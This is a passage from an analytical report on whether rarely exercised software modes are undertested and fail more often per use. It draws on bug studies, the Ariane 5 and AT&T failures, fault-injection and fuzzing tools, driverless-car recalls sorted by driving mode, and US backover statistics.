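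The study also contains some of the most direct evidence for claim 1, because the researchers examined the applications' test suites as well as their bugs. Nearly 10 percent of the unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) called code that could retry, but hardly any retries took place because temporary errors almost never happen in a test environment. Only 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the tests were about retrying, and most of those checked little more than whether the program caught the error. In about a tenth of the tests that reached retry code, developers had lowered the maximum number of retries to two, one or zero.

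When a node in a distributed system stops without warning, the other nodes have to detect the crash, clean up what the node left behind and take over its work. If the node restarts, it has to restore its own state. This process is called crash recovery. For *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018) selected 103 bugs, across four systems, from an existing database of 3,655 important issues in cloud software. Each bug needed at least one crash to trigger it and had a clear description and an available fix.

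| Root cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Missing or badly managed backups | 17 |
| A crash or restart that other nodes missed or noticed late | 18 |
| A wrong conclusion about the system's state after the crash | 17 |
| A wrong repair of that state | 29 |
| Recovery work colliding with other work at the same time | 22 |

Fourteen of the 29 wrong repairs came from leftover data that the recovery code ignored or handled too late. In one MapReduce bug, a node crashed while recording a finished task and left the task's number on a list. The system gave the task to another node, which completed it but could not record the result because the number was already on the list. In 15 of the 103 bugs, a further crash during recovery triggered the failure, similar to the pairs of rare events in the Shuttle software.

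Gao and colleagues report that 38 percent of the crash recovery bugs made a node or the whole cluster unavailable, compared with 18 percent of bugs in the database they started from. Crash recovery bugs are therefore more severe on average, but some of the difference comes from the selection, since every bug in the sample begins with a node going down. The researchers also excluded bugs that an operator's deliberate "stop" command triggered but a crash could not.

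Crash recovery bugs are also hard to fix. The first fix was incomplete for 12 of the 103 bugs, and 4 of those fixes introduced a new bug.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that had no purpose after liftoff.

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. Before launch, each unit had to align itself by working out which way was down and north, a calculation that assumes the rocket is standing still. The alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had added this feature more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane models, so that a countdown interrupted in its last few seconds could resume without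 a fresh alignment of 45 minutes or more. It had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the program tried to convert a value in the alignment calculation that depended on this speed into a signed 16-bit integer, but the value had grown past the maximum of 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, but protected only four because the computer had a workload limit of 80 percent. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

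The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception, which is a sensible response to a random hardware fault if a healthy backup is available. But the backup was running the same software on the same inputs and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swiveled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore it apart.

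The reference unit's specification left out Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit with that trajectory. The full-system simulations used a software model instead of the real units. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

The alignment function ran often, though its operation during flight drew little attention. According to Furniss, the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches; that clean record applied to a different trajectory. The rarely run part was the response to the exception, which caused the loss of the rocket even though the number that triggered it was meaningless.

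### The AT&T network collapse

AT&T's long-distance telephone network in 1990 had 114 large computerized switches. In December 1989 the company had installed new software on all of them, partly to speed up the way a switch responded when a neighbor came back into service. On January 15, 1990, the network collapsed. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces an explanation by Larry Seese, an AT&T director, and Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper, adds details of the code. The failure spread as follows:

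1. The New York switch ran into trouble, sent its neighbors a message that it was accepting no new calls and reset itself, which took four to six seconds.
2. It returned to service and began sending out messages about new calls. Under the old software, a returning switch had announced itself separately. Under the new software, its first call message served as the announcement.
3. A neighboring switch received the first message and began updating its records to show that New York was working again.
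4. A second call message arrived less than ten milliseconds after the first, before the update was complete. Because of a fault in the new code, the neighbor overwrote data that it needed.
5. The neighbor's error checks detected the damage. It switched to a backup processor, but another pair of closely spaced messages disabled that as well, so the neighbor went out of service and reset.
6. When it recovered, it sent its own backlog of calls to other switches in quick succession, which put them through steps 3 to 5.

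The fault was a single misplaced "break" instruction. In the C programming language, a "break" inside an "if" exits the whole surrounding switch statement (a block of alternatives), not just the "if". When the second message arrived early, the program therefore skipped the step that should have processed the message and went on to work that relied on it.

Each reset lasted only seconds, but the resets kept triggering one another. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that about half of the network's long-distance calls failed to connect for much of the afternoon and night. According to Burke, more than 50 million calls were blocked over nine hours, and AT&T itself lost over $60 million. Engineers ended the collapse by reducing the number of messages between switches, which gave each switch time to finish its update.

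Self-reinforcing failures have continued in newer systems. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2023) studied 33 of them in *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* and note that they often lead to large cloud outages. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar cycle in the 2011 Amazon Web Services outage. A configuration error overloaded part of the network, storage nodes that could not find space kept searching without slowing down enough, and the extra traffic made the overload worse.

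### What code coverage misses

Developers often judge a test suite by its code coverage. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the percentage of outcomes of the program's decisions, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of each "if", that the tests run. Both help find code that no test reaches. By Yuan and colleagues' count, full statement coverage of the error handlers would have exposed the faults behind 23 percent of the catastrophic failures. But a test can run a statement without exposing a serious fault in it.

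A program statement may fail only for some values. A single test of Ariane's conversion statement with a small number would have counted as full coverage of it.

Crash-recovery bugs can also depend on timing. Gao and colleagues judged that 71 of the 103 they studied appear only if the crash happens while a particular node is in a particular state. Tests that trigger crashes at other times could run every line of the recovery code and still miss all 71.

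A bug may also appear only when an operation fails repeatedly. A retry loop with no limit works if the first retry succeeds, so a test of that case can run every statement in the loop without exposing the bug. When Stoica and colleagues forced errors in retry code, they found 5 bugs by making an operation fail once and 37 by making it fail up to 100 times in a row.

Coverage measures only count code that exists, so they can't reveal the missing cleanup code in the HBase retry that left old files in place. They also don't show whether a test checks the right result. A program that retries a thousand times a second without a pause may still return the correct answer and pass an ordinary unit test.

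The AT&T case is less clear. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a coverage tool, argues that the testers either never ran the faulty branch or failed to notice the consequences. If they never ran it, a coverage report would have shown the gap. But testing the branch on one switch would have shown a short reset followed by a normal recovery, whereas the outage was severe because 114 switches triggered these resets in one another.

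Tests that resemble normal use can also take a long time to reach code that rarely runs. Hecht and colleagues reproduce results from tests of industrial plant software under three strategies. The first test case covered about half of the branches under each strategy. With acceptance tests, which were based on what the system was supposed to do, coverage stayed near 75 percent until about the 200th test and then rose above 95 percent, probably because testers had moved on to rare conditions. Tests with a plant simulator never covered much more than 65 percent, because the simulator could produce faults in the plant but not in the computers or data links. Tests with inputs chosen uniformly at random reached 95 percent after about 50 tests.

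### Forcing the rare paths to run

Fault injection makes the rare condition happen on purpose. Stoica and colleagues built a tool, Wasabi, that adds fault injection to developers' existing tests. Wasabi first uses conventional code analysis and the language model GPT-4 to find places in the program where an error should lead to a retry. It then runs an existing unit test that reaches such a place and makes the operation fail there, once or up to 100 times. Because the original tests were not written to check retries, Wasabi adds three checks. It reports a bug if the program keeps retrying without a limit, retries without pausing, or ends with a different error from the injected one.

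Wasabi's fault injection found 42 bugs in eight applications and raised 21 false alarms. The researchers also ran the original test suites many times without Wasabi, and none of those runs exercised the faulty retry logic. Using the existing tests, Wasabi could reach only 135 of the 323 retry structures it had identified, partly because it can't trigger retries that depend on error codes. GPT-4 and another analysis tool found 87 bugs in the source code, 20 of which fault injection had also found, for a total of 109 across both methods. The researchers themselves decided which reports were real bugs.

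Injecting errors at random is less efficient when a failure depends on an unusual sequence of events. The Hadoop developers already had a framework for injecting errors, and it probably missed the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. Yuan's team recommends starting from the error handler instead and working backward to a test that reaches it.

Gao's *Common Data Guided Crash Injection for Cloud Systems* describes Deminer, a tool that automates part of the search for crash recovery bugs. Deminer records how a system uses critical data during a correct run, predicts when a crash is most likely to cause trouble, and crashes the system at those moments. It found six crash recovery bugs in ZooKeeper, HBase and HDFS.

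Fuzzing looks for rare paths by varying a program's inputs. A fuzzer makes small changes to sample inputs, runs the program on each result and keeps the inputs that reach new code for further changes. Without further guidance, most of its runs follow the paths that are easiest to reach. FairFuzz, which Caroline Lemieux and Koushik Sen introduced in 2018, counts how many inputs have taken each branch and concentrates on the rarest branches. It identifies the parts of an input that can change without losing the rare branch and changes only those. In Lemieux and Sen's tests, it gained branch coverage faster than AFL, the standard fuzzer on which they based it. *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) applies coverage guidance to crashes and restarts, where the trigger is the timing of a fault rather than an unusual input.

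These methods all deliberately seek out unusual conditions. Their results show that ordinary tests miss bugs, which supports claim 1, but the 42 bugs found by forcing errors are little evidence of how often users would run into them.

### How often the code ran

The Yuan, Stoica and Gao studies all began with bug reports and did not measure how often the code ran in normal operation, so their results cannot settle claim 2, about failures per use. This also makes some of their percentages easy to misread. For example, 58 percent of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample required starting some service. Every system has to start its services, so this figure would be high even if startup were very reliable, and it is not evidence that startup is dangerous.

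Hecht and colleagues report two older comparisons, one of them from a French telephone switch. Its software consisted of ordinary call handling and "defense" code for exceptions. The defense code was 20 percent smaller than the call-handling code but contributed about 2.5 times as much to the failures that brought the system down, or roughly three times as much per line. The per-line figure adjusts for the amount of code but not for how often each part ran.

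The other comparison covers software for the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Project staff picked five segments that ran frequently and five that ran rarely, including exception handling, initialization and calibration. Testing had found fewer faults for their size in the rarely run segments. In operation, the rarely run segments had more faults for their size, even though the frequently run segments had far more running time. Failures in the frequently run code came earlier in the first year, while the rarely run code took much longer to debug.

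This study gives the strongest support for claim 2, because code that runs less and fails more must have a higher failure rate. It also fits the explanation that testing and early use removed faults from the busy code and left them in the rest. But it covers ten segments of one system, and the staff sorted them by judgment, without measured running times, so nobody can calculate how much higher the rate was.

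In a NASA-sponsored experiment, teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that had to keep producing correct acceleration readings as its sensors failed. Outside testers then simulated the sensor failures. The programs coped with a first sensor failure in slightly over 99 percent of tests. They failed more than ten times as often after a second sensor failure, and in most tests after a third. Because the experiment counted every trial, these are true failure rates per use, but the results include no rate for normal operation to compare them with.

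## What driverless-car recalls show, mode by mode

US law requires developers of driverless cars to report safety defects in their software, and the reports are public. Most describe what a car was doing when something went wrong, so they can be sorted by operating mode.

### What a software recall is

In the United States, a safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a product has a safety defect, together with a plan for fixing it. In its order on crash reporting, NHTSA classes an automated driving system (ADS) as "motor vehicle equipment", so recall law covers driving software as well as brakes and airbags. The company that develops the software files the notice, even if it has never sold a car.

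Companies such as Waymo and Zoox own their driverless fleets and update the software themselves, often before they file the recall report, so cars rarely need to go to a garage for an ADS recall. When no update is ready, the company can restrict where or when the cars drive. It must later describe the final remedy in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after a recall over flooded roads in May 2026.

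Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), on the crash in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, follows a standard form. It gives the number of affected vehicles and the dates of the software, and describes the defect, the risk, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. The form also has a field for the cause, which Cruise did not report. It has no field for which maneuver the car was making, how often the fleet makes it or how the company had tested it, although some companies volunteer such details in their account of events.

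### Nineteen recalls

NHTSA called a March 2022 recall by the startup Pony.ai the "first recall of an automated driving system", as David Shepardson reported for Reuters. By early December 2026 there had been at least 19 such recalls. The table leaves out recalls of driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the driving.

The modes in the table are driving forward, reversing, pulling over, waiting (which includes deciding when to move off again), and responding to a crash or an internal fault. Forward driving includes turns, lane changes and braking in traffic. The other modes count as low-salience.

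Each recall is classified by the mode the car was in during the dangerous behavior the company reported. If the report describes an actual event, the mode during that event counts, even if the same defect could have caused trouble in another mode. The classification is doubtful if the company names no maneuver or if its description covers two modes.

| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Defect | Mode |
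|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Pony.ai | 3 | A false alarm shut down the ADS in a moving car | Low-salience: responding to a fault |
| August 2022 | Cruise | 80 | Car braked hard during a left turn across traffic | Forward |
| April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Car misjudged the movement of an articulated bus | Forward |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Car could pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still | Low-salience: responding to a crash |
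| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Car misjudged the movement of a towed pickup | Forward |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Car could hit poles standing within the roadway | Low-salience: pulling over |
| August 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Unexpected braking with road users close behind | Forward |
| March 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Unexpected hard braking | Forward |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Car misjudged vehicles creeping out of driveways | Forward |
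| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Collisions with gates and chains | Doubtful: no maneuver given |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Stopped car could move off beside a person on the ground | Low-salience: waiting |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Car moved on too early when yielding to a school bus | Doubtful: waiting or forward |
| December 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Needless crossing of lane lines near intersections | Forward |
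| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Car slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop | Forward |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Car drove into freeway construction zones | Forward |
| July 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Car failed to respond to heavy smoke | Forward |
| August 2026 | Avride | 223 | Unsafe moves into adjacent lanes | Forward |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Car drove in closed freeway lanes | Forward |
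| November 2026 | Waymo | unclear | Errors at intersections where people direct traffic | Forward |

Thirteen of the 19 recalls concern forward driving, four concern low-salience modes and two are doubtful. Low-salience modes account for between 21 and 32 percent of the recalls, depending on whether the doubtful two are included. If companies had made forward driving safe but left dangerous faults in everything else, most of the recalls should have concerned low-salience modes.

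All four of the clear low-salience cases are among the first 11 recalls, up to May 2025. Of the eight recalls since then, seven concern forward driving and one is doubtful. This change may have occurred because developers improved how their cars stop and wait, or because the cars met more hazards as Waymo took its fleet onto freeways.

The number of low-salience cases depends on the rule for classifying recalls. The defect behind Waymo's pole collision could have caused a crash on any path that passed too close to a pole, and Pony.ai's false alarm arose while the car was driving forward. An analyst who classified recalls by where the fault began could count both under forward driving, leaving only two clear low-salience cases.

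### The Cruise crash of October 2023

After a collision, software called the Collision Detection Subsystem made a Cruise car either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The response depended on the kind of road user involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the collision appeared. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but it is dangerous if someone is lying in front of the wheels.

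On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw the person to the ground directly in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped.

The subsystem registered the impact as a side collision and triggered a pull-over maneuver. The car set off again and dragged the pedestrian forward. According to Cruise, the same thing could happen after other collisions in which a pedestrian was on the ground in the car's path.

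The recall covered 950 units of the driverless software, in versions dating from October 26, 2021 to October 26, 2023. Cruise changed the subsystem so that a car in the same situation would stay still, and installed the update first in test cars with human supervisors. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the letter acknowledging the recall, states that any further movement after a crash can worsen an injury or cause another collision.

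The pedestrian was hit by another car, hit by the Cruise car and then dragged. Only the dragging happened during the pull-over. Cruise's report doesn't separate the injuries by cause, so even in this well-documented case it is hard to say how much of the harm a low-salience mode caused.

NHTSA began its investigation with a question about ordinary driving, which was whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It had two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The investigation ended with a recall over how the software behaved after a collision. By then Cruise had gone out of business, and none of its systems were driving on public roads.

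### How many miles it would take to find the fault

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million miles at the higher collision rate, or 300 million at the lower, to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such collision.

If all 950 cars had each driven 100 miles every day, an invented but plausible figure, the fleet would have needed between 10 months and almost nine years. The chance of the fault appearing within 5 million miles was about 39 percent at the higher rate and 5 percent at the lower, so a clean record over that distance would have been no reason for confidence.

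Few of those miles would have tested the decision that failed, because the car makes it only after hitting someone, and Cruise cars rarely did. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to behavior after a crash. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and in five a Cruise car hit the pedestrian. The car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

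The car made the wrong choice after at least one of the five collisions. If it responded properly to the other four, the observed failure rate is 20 percent per pedestrian collision, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. A rate near the middle of that range would be far too high for any routine maneuver, yet it would barely affect a fleet's crash rate per mile.

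Targeted tests avoid the wait for such a situation to arise on the road, because a simulation can begin with a person already on the ground and vary the angle of impact, the person's position and the first sensor reading. Three hundred independent scenarios without a mistake would put the failure rate below about 1 percent for situations like those tested. Cruise did something similar in its three-week review after the crash, searching its driving data and running extensive simulations.

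That speed shows such testing was feasible, but it isn't evidence that Cruise had neglected it, because by then the engineers knew what to look for. Cruise describes the simulations that followed the crash but doesn't say how, before putting the cars on the road, it had tested the choice between staying put and pulling over. The case is therefore consistent with claim 1, that low-salience modes are undertested, but doesn't establish it.

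### A second car beside a person on the ground

Nineteen months later, a Zoox robotaxi came close to a similar accident. On May 8, 2025, in San Francisco, someone riding an e-scooter ran into an empty, stationary Zoox car and fell right beside it. The car then began to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) traces the problem to speeds below half a meter per second, or about 1 mile per hour. At those speeds, the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to the car, and the car could then drive off. Zoox considered this loss of tracking highly unlikely while the car was moving. Zoox also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but cited it as protection for collisions at higher speeds.

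This is the clearest evidence in any of the recalls for claim 2, that low-salience modes are more likely to fail per use. Zoox compared the same task, keeping track of a nearby person, in two states of the same car, and judged the tracking less reliable when the car was stopped or about to leave. But Zoox published no failure rates, and the comparison covers only one kind of error.

Zoox suspended all driverless operations, found the cause within a week and installed new software by May 21. The defective versions had been in use since August 2024, nine months after Cruise's recall described the danger of starting to move with a person on the ground nearby. Cruise's software misread an impact and Zoox's lost track of a person, but a test that placed a dummy close to a stopped car and then told the car to leave might have caught either fault.

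### Pony.ai's shutdown

Pony.ai's recall covered only three test cars. The company explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) that a diagnostic check compared records of the car's location. Computers store most fractions with tiny rounding errors. On October 28, 2021, in Fremont, California, the check wrongly flagged one of these errors as a real mismatch and shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving.

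Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt. Shepardson reports that the car had just turned right and that California suspended the company's permit for driverless testing that December.

The false alarm alone was harmless, because the car's estimate of its position was correct. The damage came from the system's response, which was to shut down, much as Ariane 5's guidance units shut down over a number that no longer mattered. Pony.ai fixed the check to interpret rounding errors correctly. That removes this false alarm, but a genuine fault might still shut down the system in the middle of a turn, and the company mentioned no change to the shutdown itself when it described the remedy.

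### Pulling over beside a pole

Robotaxis routinely pull over, at pickups and drop-offs as well as in emergencies. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the official report, lists the speed as 8 miles per hour.

Four conditions had to hold for the defect to cause a collision, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024):

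1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Only the third condition involves pulling over, which Waymo gives as an example. The weakness was in the map and the software's judgment of objects, both of which the car also uses to drive forward. Pulling over exposed the weakness by bringing the car to the side of the alley, where the poles were.

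*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on Philip Koopman's blog, treats the crash as a problem of validation, which means showing that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Koopman was willing to bet that the car could have driven down the middle of that alley without difficulty. If so, the car would have passed a test of normal driving in the same alley, and also a test of pulling over on an ordinary street with a curb. The same reasoning applies to Cruise. A car that handles pedestrians well while driving can still respond badly after hitting one, so the two behaviors need separate tests.

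### Gates, chains and school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains but gives neither the speeds nor the maneuvers. The collisions therefore can't all be assigned to low-speed driving or any other single mode. NHTSA asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. Some of the cars may have been entering parking lots or turning around, and others may have been driving along a road closed with a chain.

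The school-bus recall is doubtful for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus with flashing red lights and then went on too soon. If a car had already stopped, it failed at waiting. But in the first known case, on September 22, 2025, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour and continued, so it arguably never began to wait.

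The error came from a conflict between two sensible goals, stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which Waymo had defined to include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software could classify a car that was yielding to a bus as blocking it, and have the car drive on to clear the way. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behavior before, so earlier tests of stopping for school buses could have been sound and still have missed the error.

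Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on November 17. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

### Tesla's Smart Summon

Some ordinary cars also have low-salience modes. Tesla's Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone to call a parked car across a parking lot. In January 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the feature had hit posts and parked vehicles. Because the owner has to watch the car and can stop it by releasing a button on the phone, Smart Summon is a driver-assistance feature and doesn't count as an ADS in the table.

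### Recalls that concern forward driving

At least five of the 13 forward-driving recalls involved wrong predictions of where another road user would go. In the crash behind Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a Cruise car was turning left when another car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a lane for right turns and buses. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn into the Cruise car's path, and braked. The other driver went straight on and hit the rear of the Cruise car. The police considered the other driver, who was speeding, mostly at fault.

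Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a car that ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had detected both sections of the bus, then stopped detecting the front one and treated it as still moving ahead with the rear section behind it, although the bus was slowing down.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which two Waymo cars hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) involves a car that crept forward out of a driveway and then stopped. When a Zoox vehicle was traveling above 40 miles per hour, its software could overestimate the chance that the other car would pull out, and choose a path that left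 the Zoox unable to avoid a crash.

The two recalls for unexpected braking also partly belong here. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be connected with its cars' braking when vehicles or cyclists came up quickly from behind. Zoox reported two crashes in April 2024 in which motorcycles ran into the back of its test cars. In one, the software wrongly expected a collision with that motorcycle. *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025), a listing of the Zoox recall, lists 258 affected vehicles.

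In another group of recalls, cars drove into places they should have avoided. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident on a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The empty car detected water that might have made the road impassable, but it only slowed down. Waymo responded immediately by keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

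Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes because the software failed to recognize the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the sixth recall in the series, matching the table's count for Waymo.

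Five months later, Waymo filed two more recalls, days after California barred its cars from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was again about closed freeway lanes, and the other about intersections where a person directs traffic. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871 vehicles instead of 4,488. The June figure was also 3,871, so the report may have repeated an old number. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

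Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) identifies smoke as the hazard. An empty robotaxi entered the scene of a fire, braked hard and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, apparently without trouble. No other recall report in the table describes a car reversing.

The other two recalls concern lane discipline. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) reports 62 cases of cars needlessly crossing lane lines near intersections, some of which could leave a car stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) followed an NHTSA investigation into 21 incidents. The software could move a car into an adjacent lane without yielding, and sometimes left the human supervisor too little time to intervene.

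Most of these cases are edge cases, which companies and researchers have long worried about, and the recalls suggest that they were right to. But the Zoox and Avride recalls involved lane changes and intersection crossings, which are part of everyday driving, and they show that even the most familiar mode can have common faults.

### How long the defects lasted

The dates in the reports give little sign that defects went unnoticed longer in low-salience modes, as one would expect if developers tested those modes less. In the four low-salience recalls, the affected software had been in use for between 4 and 27 months, with a median of about 17. In ten of the forward-driving recalls, it had been in use for about 2 to 50 months, with a median of about 15.

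These figures are rough. Waymo used the same starting date, March 17, 2022, for most of its recalls, including the one about freeway construction zones. That date probably marks the first relevant version of the whole system, so it is weak evidence of when a particular fault appeared. A fault can also last a long time because its trigger is rare, even if the developers tested the rest of the mode carefully.

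### What recalls cannot show

Companies and NHTSA have considerable freedom in deciding what becomes a recall. At least seven of the 19 came after NHTSA had opened an investigation or asked for a report. Pony.ai corrected its software on the evening of the crash but filed only four months later, at NHTSA's request. Cruise disagreed with the agency about unexpected braking and filed to end the investigation. Zoox had also argued that its braking problems were not a safety defect. But Waymo filed within three weeks of one of its empty cars hitting a pole at 8 miles per hour. The table could have looked quite different if other lawyers or another regulator had made these decisions.

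Crash reports also influence which problems NHTSA investigates, so the agency may miss failures that happen while a car is waiting. A car that stops in the wrong place and blocks a fire engine can do serious harm without hitting anything. Recalls can happen without a crash, as in the school-bus case, but that case involved a string of traffic citations.

A simple count of recalls also gives a dented pole the same weight as a dragged pedestrian. The Cruise crash was probably the most harmful event behind any of the recalls, and it provides almost all of the recalls' support for claim 3, that low-salience modes cause a substantial share of total harm. The other three low-salience recalls involved a damaged street sign, a dented utility pole and a near miss. The number of vehicles recalled doesn't measure harm either, because it mostly reflects the size of a company's fleet.

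Claim 2 requires knowing how many times the cars performed a maneuver, and only one of the reports gives that number for a particular maneuver. Cruise counted one incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 22,000 turns or as low as one in 4.9 million. Even an estimate this loose would be useful for pull-overs or for moving off after a stop, but no company has reported how many times its cars did either.

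The missing figures could reverse the conclusion. Excluding the two doubtful recalls, four recalls involved low-salience modes and 13 involved forward driving. If driverless cars spent 5 percent of their time in low-salience modes, those modes would have produced nearly six times as many recalls per hour as forward driving. If waiting at lights and for passengers brought that share to 40 percent, they would have produced less than half as many per hour.

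## Which driving modes crash statistics and official tests count

Crash statistics cover many more events than recall reports do, but they can miss a mode if its crashes happen off public roads or don't meet the official definition of a crash.

### People hit by reversing vehicles

NHTSA's census of US road deaths, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, includes only crashes connected with a public road. NHTSA acknowledges that the census omits fatal crashes that happen entirely in driveways, in parking lots or on farms. People do much of their reversing in these places.

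A backover is an accident in which a reversing vehicle hits a person. NHTSA's *Vehicle Backover Avoidance Technology Study* added death certificates to the crash records and estimated at least 183 backover deaths a year. Two laws required NHTSA to start regularly counting deaths and injuries that happen off public roads. NHTSA considered police reports, hospital records, insurance data and newspaper stories as sources. It says the resulting system covers crashes on private roads, in parking lots and in driveways, and non-crash accidents such as a vehicle falling on someone underneath it.

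The new system estimated 1,747 deaths and 841,000 injuries for 2007, according to the Legal Examiner. Reversing vehicles killed 221 of these people and injured about 14,000, and Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Report* (2009) adds that 99 of the dead were 14 or younger. NHTSA added the 221 deaths to an average of 71 backover deaths a year on public roads, for a total of 292. About three-quarters of the known backover deaths therefore happened outside the census.

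These counts were part of the case for the US rear-camera rule. Since May 2018, every new car and light truck has needed a camera that shows the driver the area behind the vehicle.

The figures give little support to claim 3, that low-salience modes cause a substantial share of total harm. About 41,000 people died on US public roads in 2007, and backover deaths add less than 1 percent to that total.

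The crash statistics are less clear on claim 2, that low-salience modes are more likely to fail per use. Off public roads in 2007, vehicles moving forward killed 393 pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, and reversing vehicles killed 221, or 36 percent of the combined total. Reversing is deadlier per mile if it makes up less than 36 percent of the distance driven in these places. It very likely does in parking lots, but many people back out of driveways and drive in forward, so reversing may be close to half of the distance there.

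A more recent US rule requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, but only at speeds of 6.2 miles per hour or more, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why Does the Vision Zero Movement Stop at the Edge of the Road* (2024). Most cars that hit someone in a driveway, whether driving forward or in reverse, are going slower than that.

### What operators of driverless cars must report

The main source of data on driverless-car crashes is a reporting order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. In a letter to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles (IIHS, 2026).

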